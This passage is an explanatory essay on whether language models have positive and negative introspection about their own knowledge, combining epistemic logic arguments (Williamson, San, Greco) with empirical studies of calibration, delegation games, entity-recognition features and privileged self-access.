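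The arrows in this example are not transitive, so positive introspection was bound to fail, but Williamson still needs a reason to draw them this way. *KK, Knowledge, Knowability* (San, 2023) sets out Williamson's argument as a derivation, which can be applied to this tree. The model's margin for error means that if it knows the tree is at most n metres tall, the tree is at most n − 1 metres tall. Otherwise the model could not rule out that the tree is n + 1 metres tall. Suppose the model knows this principle, and the tree is 9 metres tall.

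1. The model knows that the tree is at most 10 metres tall. (Assumption)
2. It knows that it knows this. (Positive introspection)
3. It knows that the tree is at most 9 metres tall. (From 2 and the principle, by closure)
4. It knows that it knows this. (Positive introspection)
5. It knows that the tree is at most 8 metres tall. (From 4 and the principle, by closure)
6. The tree is at most 8 metres tall. (Truth axiom, which contradicts the assumption)

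Anyone who wants to keep positive introspection has to reject closure or deny that the model can know its own margin for error.

### The defence of positive introspection

Stalnaker keeps positive introspection, and his view of belief as what would be knowledge in normal conditions suggests a reply. Each world can specify how tall the tree looks as well as how tall it is. If the tree looks 9 metres tall and normal errors are at most a metre, the accessible worlds are those where it looks 9 and is 8, 9 or 10. The same three worlds are accessible from the one where it looks 9 and is 10, because the tree looks the same there. Accessibility is now transitive, so positive introspection holds. A critic will ask why an error of one metre is normal and a slightly larger one is not. If the model can't rule out the larger error when it has already made the smaller one, we are back to the row of worlds,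 where positive introspection fails.

San also discusses two arguments by Daniel Greco. One starts from how absurd it sounds to say "It's raining, but I don't know whether I know that it is". If people should assert only what they know, the absurdity would make sense if nobody could know what that sentence says, and positive introspection would explain why nobody could. San replies that the argument supports at most the weaker principle that someone who knows p cannot rule out knowing that they know it. In the tree example, p satisfies this principle even in world 9, because world 8 is accessible from there and KKp is true in world 8.

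Greco's other argument is about coordination. Suppose the members of a team must all enter the same code to defuse a bomb, which explodes if only some of them do. If headquarters sends the code over an open channel, they all enter it. If it sends each of them a private message, each may think nobody else has the code, and not enter it. Everyone knows the code in both cases, but only the open channel lets them know that the others know it, that the others know that they know it, and so on. Greco argues that positive introspection explains how people can reach all these levels of knowledge. If I know that I know the code, and you are clearly in the same position, I can know that you know it too.

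A compromise would be to say that an agent could always come to know what it knows, even if it hasn't. San considers two weakened principles, in which ◇ means "it is possible that" and has nothing to do with belief:

- Kp → ◇KKp: if the agent knows p, it could know that it knows p.
- ¬Kp → ◇K¬Kp: if the agent does not know p, it could know that it does not.

San proves that the two together imply full positive and negative introspection, though both look harmless. San first shows that p → KKMp, where Mp is short for ¬K¬p, "the agent cannot rule out p".

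1. Suppose that p is true and KKMp is false. Call this whole statement s.
2. Ms. (Nobody can know that a true statement is false)
3. ◇KMs. (From 2, by the second weakened principle)
4. ◇◇◇KKKMs. (From 3, by the first weakened principle, used twice)
5. KKKMs implies KKKMp, because s includes p.
6. KKKMs also implies ¬KKKMp, because s includes ¬KKMp.
7. So 4 makes a contradiction possible, and s cannot be true.

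Suppose Kp. Applying the result to Kp gives KKMKp. MKp implies p, because if p were false, the same result applied to ¬p would mean the agent knew it did not know p. So KKMKp implies KKp, which is positive introspection. Negative introspection then follows by a standard argument.

Almost all epistemologists reject negative introspection, so they must reject at least one of the weakened principles. San applies this to any procedure that reports, for every proposition, whether the agent knows it. If the procedure never erred, and the agent could always come to know what it reported, both weakened principles would hold. So if either kind of full introspection fails, any such procedure whose results the agent can always come to know must sometimes be wrong. A tester who makes a model answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knows something should therefore expect some errors, and could allow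 "I can't tell" as a third answer.

### Scoring both kinds of introspection

Suppose a tester has checked a model's answers to 1,000 questions for belief, truth and luck, and found that the model knows 600 of the answers. The tester then asks the model, for each question, whether it knows the answer.

| | Says "I know" | Says "I don't know" | Total | Correct self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 540 | 60 | 600 | 90% (positive introspection) |
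| Does not know it | 120 | 280 | 400 | 70% (negative introspection) |

A model that always says "I know" would score 100% for positive introspection and 0% for negative introspection. One that says "I know" at random two thirds of the time would score about 67% and 33%. When a model's reports are unrelated to what it knows, the two scores add up to about 100%, compared with 160% for this model. A tester therefore has to publish both scores.

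Confidently invented answers come from the 120 questions in the bottom row, which the model wrongly claims to know. It will probably answer these with a name or a date as confidently as it answers the 540 questions it correctly claims to know. Here, 18% of its claims to know are false. If the model knew only 100 of the 1,000 answers and its two scores stayed the same, it would claim to know 90 answers that it knew and 270 that it didn't, so 75% of its claims would be false. A model with decent introspection can therefore still invent most of its answers on an obscure subject.

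For some of the 60 denials, the tester may have mistaken a guess for knowledge. In those cases, the model would have been right to say that it didn't know.

### Asking for confidence

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked early Anthropic models to propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. They also trained the model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. For this training, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know".

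The predictions were measured by AUROC, the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained only on trivia scored 0.864 on new trivia questions, but 0.606 on a task that involved filling in a passage's missing word. Training on several kinds of task, including the missing-word task, raised the score on that task to 0.853. So much of what the model had learned from trivia about its own knowledge did not carry over to the missing-word task.

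In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 newer models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

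Five models scored worse than 0.1875, but the Brier score also depends on how many questions a model gets right, so these scores alone don't show that the models' confidence was wrong. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.24. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 is clearer evidence of poor calibration, because a calibrated model should not average above 0.25.

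One group of questions in the benchmark tested negative introspection. For example, one asked for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Most models treated their answers as guesses and reported 25% confidence.

Language models may be worse at recognizing their own ignorance when a question looks answerable. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that when the evidence was hard to find, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 answers with a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in them averaged 98.4%, but only 81.4% were right. Of the 26 wrong answers it gave with at least 60% confidence, 22 came with 90% or more. If we treat those 22 as claims to know, the model recognized its ignorance in only 4 of the 26 cases, or 15%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the documents were clean and mildly overconfident when the evidence was hard to find.

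A model can be overconfident and still be able to rank problems by how likely it is to solve them. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures in geometry, which the model chose because it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling each one. After unsuitable conjectures were removed, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, so it should have settled about 54 if its estimates were accurate. It settled 9, or 10.3%. But its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, and it settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. Choosing problems with high estimates favours those the model overestimated, so the gap between its estimates and its results would probably be smaller on problems that someone else chose.

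These estimates concern what the model could find out rather than what it already knew. Even for ordinary questions, a model can expect to be right without knowing the answer. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, someone asks for a composite number (a whole number above 1 that is not prime) between 1 and 100. A model that picked a number at random would be right about three times in four, and it could predict this accurately without knowing whether any particular number was composite.

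### Games that reward self-knowledge

A model's statements about its confidence may imitate what people write in similar situations. Psychologists who study animals can't ask for such statements, so they let an animal skip a question when it is uncertain. Ackerman (2025) adapted this idea for 17 language models in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*.

In the Delegate Game, the model sees how often a teammate answered earlier questions correctly. It then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximize the team's score. Suppose the model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and the teammate gets 60% right on any subject. If the model can't tell which answers it knows, the team scores about 60. If it can tell exactly, it answers those 60 and passes the other 40 to the teammate, who gets 24 right, for a total of 84.

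Ackerman had already recorded each model's answers to the same questions, so he could check whether the models passed on questions they had got wrong. After he controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length, the correlation between passing and having been wrong never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. For some models he could also measure how widely they had spread their probability over the possible answers. This uncertainty predicted their choices better than their earlier errors did, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model.

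The models often relied on misleading signs of difficulty. For example, several gave their teammate more of the questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the teammate well enough to beat both its own score and the teammate's, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. But a low score in this game does not always mean poor self-knowledge, because some models hardly ever passed a question on, even to a teammate with a perfect record.

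Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model knows what it believes. The model sees a question again and reads that its earlier answer, which the prompt does not show, was wrong. It then has to choose a different one. In a comparison version, it reads only that the earlier answer was lost. A model that could work out what it had said would always change its answer in the first version. The best models changed theirs at most about half as often as they should have. Only three models, all from OpenAI, improved on both multiple-choice sets in a way that none of the simpler strategies he considered, such as choosing at random, could explain.

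These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones generally did better, so current models may well play both games better.

### Features that mark familiar names

The third method looks for a sign of self-knowledge in the activations. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked small models from Google and Meta about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

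One feature was active mostly on known names, such as LeBron James. Another was active mostly on unknown names, such as the invented player Wilson Brown, and even on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Both features showed this pattern for all four kinds of name.

The features also affected what the model did. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer almost every question about unknown names, and also one about a well-known player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it invented facts about Wilson Brown, after previously saying it could not answer questions about him. The "unknown" feature seems to work by reducing attention to the name in later parts of the model, which makes it harder to retrieve facts about it.

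This suggests that a model may confidently invent facts when it recognizes a name but has stored few facts about it. However, the features mark names, and Kp concerns a single fact. A model that recognizes LeBron James may still not know his mother's birthday. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that partly separated right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.732.

Gemma's statements about its own knowledge were less reliable than its features. When asked "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" or the same question about other unknown names, it leaned towards "yes". This is a failure of negative introspection, even though Gemma's activations contained a signal that could have corrected the answer. Strengthening the features changed these answers only slightly.

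### Do models have special access to themselves?

A model could predict which questions it will answer correctly by judging how hard each one looks, as an outside observer could. To test whether models also know things about themselves that an observer can't learn from their behaviour, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. Each model predicted its own answers better than a different model trained on the same facts about those answers, and the researchers concluded that a model has privileged access to its own behaviour.

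Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that two models can differ in many ways, so one may predict itself better than the other just because it is more similar to itself. They tested 21 models without special training, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. In one experiment, they took pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical, and compared the probabilities a model gave to the two sentences with its answer when asked which was better English.

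If models could introspect, a model's answers about grammar should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues found no sign of this. The models' answers and probabilities both usually favoured the grammatical sentence, but agreed only weakly with each other. A second experiment, on predicting words, also showed no sign of privileged access. These results don't contradict those of Binder and colleagues, whose models had been trained to predict their own behaviour. The experiments covered grammar and word prediction, so a model might still have some special access to its knowledge of facts.

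In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models could detect a change to their activations. He added a pattern that stood for a concept, such as "dogs", and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. The models sometimes detected and named the concept, and they rarely reported an injected thought when he had added nothing.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that the models in Lindsey's experiment were only noticing that something was odd. They added a condition that left the model's activations alone but included lines in the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B could detect changes to their activations, as in Lindsey's experiment, but they also reported such changes when only the prompt was odd. When asked to choose between a changed prompt,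 changed activations and no change, they could not reliably tell the first two apart. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might do better.

They also re-examined experiments in which a model is given sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then predicts the labels of new sentences. In one experiment, the labels reflected how strongly the model favoured a fact from memory, such as "Paris", over a false claim in the prompt, such as "Rome". Gemma 3 27B correctly predicted the labels for the remembered fact 48% of the time. A simple classifier given only the initial vectors for two names, and no later activations, was right 57% of the time. The model's success is therefore not evidence that it was using its own internal state.

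Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a separate process that monitors the model's other processing, and that behaviour alone can't show that such a process exists. Positive introspection requires less, despite its name, because KKp only requires the model to know that it knows p, by whatever means. A student may know that she knows the capitals of Europe because a teacher marked her test. A model that could reliably infer what it knew from similar evidence could satisfy KKp too.

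### Why a correct self-report is not yet KKp

A model that answers "I know" about something it knows may be right by luck. The model in the table that always answers "I know" is right 600 times, but it would have given the same answer if it hadn't known. A model that answers "I know" whenever most people would find the question easy does better, though its answer may still depend on how easy the question is rather than on whether the model knows.

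Kadavath and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations using two models of similar ability, A and B, which they trained on different text. They selected trivia questions that only one model got right and compared the average probability that each model gave to answering correctly.

| | Questions only A got right (650) | Questions only B got right (826) |
|---|---|---|
| A's prediction for itself | 46.3% | 40.8% |
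| B's prediction for itself | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model was more confident about the questions it could answer itself, so the predictions reflected more than the questions' general difficulty. But the difference was only 6 or 7 percentage points.

A tester can also apply the sensitivity condition to Kp by checking that the model would not believe it knew p if it didn't (¬Kp > ¬BKp). This is much easier to test than the sensitivity of a belief about Canberra, because the tester can give the model knowledge or take it away by changing the prompt. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the model's estimated probability of knowing the answer was 18%. Adding an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%.

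The model could have learned only that questions with an article attached are easier. A better test would include articles on the right subject that leave out the answer. The researchers ran a similar test using hints for mathematics problems. Hints taken from other problems lowered the model's confidence, as they should, but hints that led to wrong answers partly fooled it.

### Is there anyone to introspect?

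In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that language models cannot introspect because there is no lasting subject to do it. Introspection takes time, and even philosophers who doubt that people have a self think that a person's earlier and later mental states must be connected in the right way, for example through memories and persisting beliefs. She follows Jonathan Birch in arguing that chatbots lack this connection. Each step of a conversation is a separate run of the program, perhaps in a different data centre, and only the written record links them. She compares a chatbot's output to the diary of a fictional character, which can sound introspective although the character does not exist.

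She grants that some readers will accept a subject that exists only for a moment, so she offers a second argument. People who introspect can be wrong about what they feel but not about who is feeling it. Comsa and Shanahan asked a model to judge whether its temperature setting was high or low, and it did so from the style of the text it had just written. It could have judged another model's text in the same way, so the method didn't establish whose temperature it was estimating.

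This is a good objection to treating that experiment as introspection. It is weaker against the familiarity features, because they arise in the model's own activations rather than in text anyone could read. And if KKp allows knowledge by inference, a model could satisfy it without introspecting in Zakharova's sense. Her argument still makes it important to decide whether "I" in "I know who won the election" refers to the weights or to the whole chatbot.
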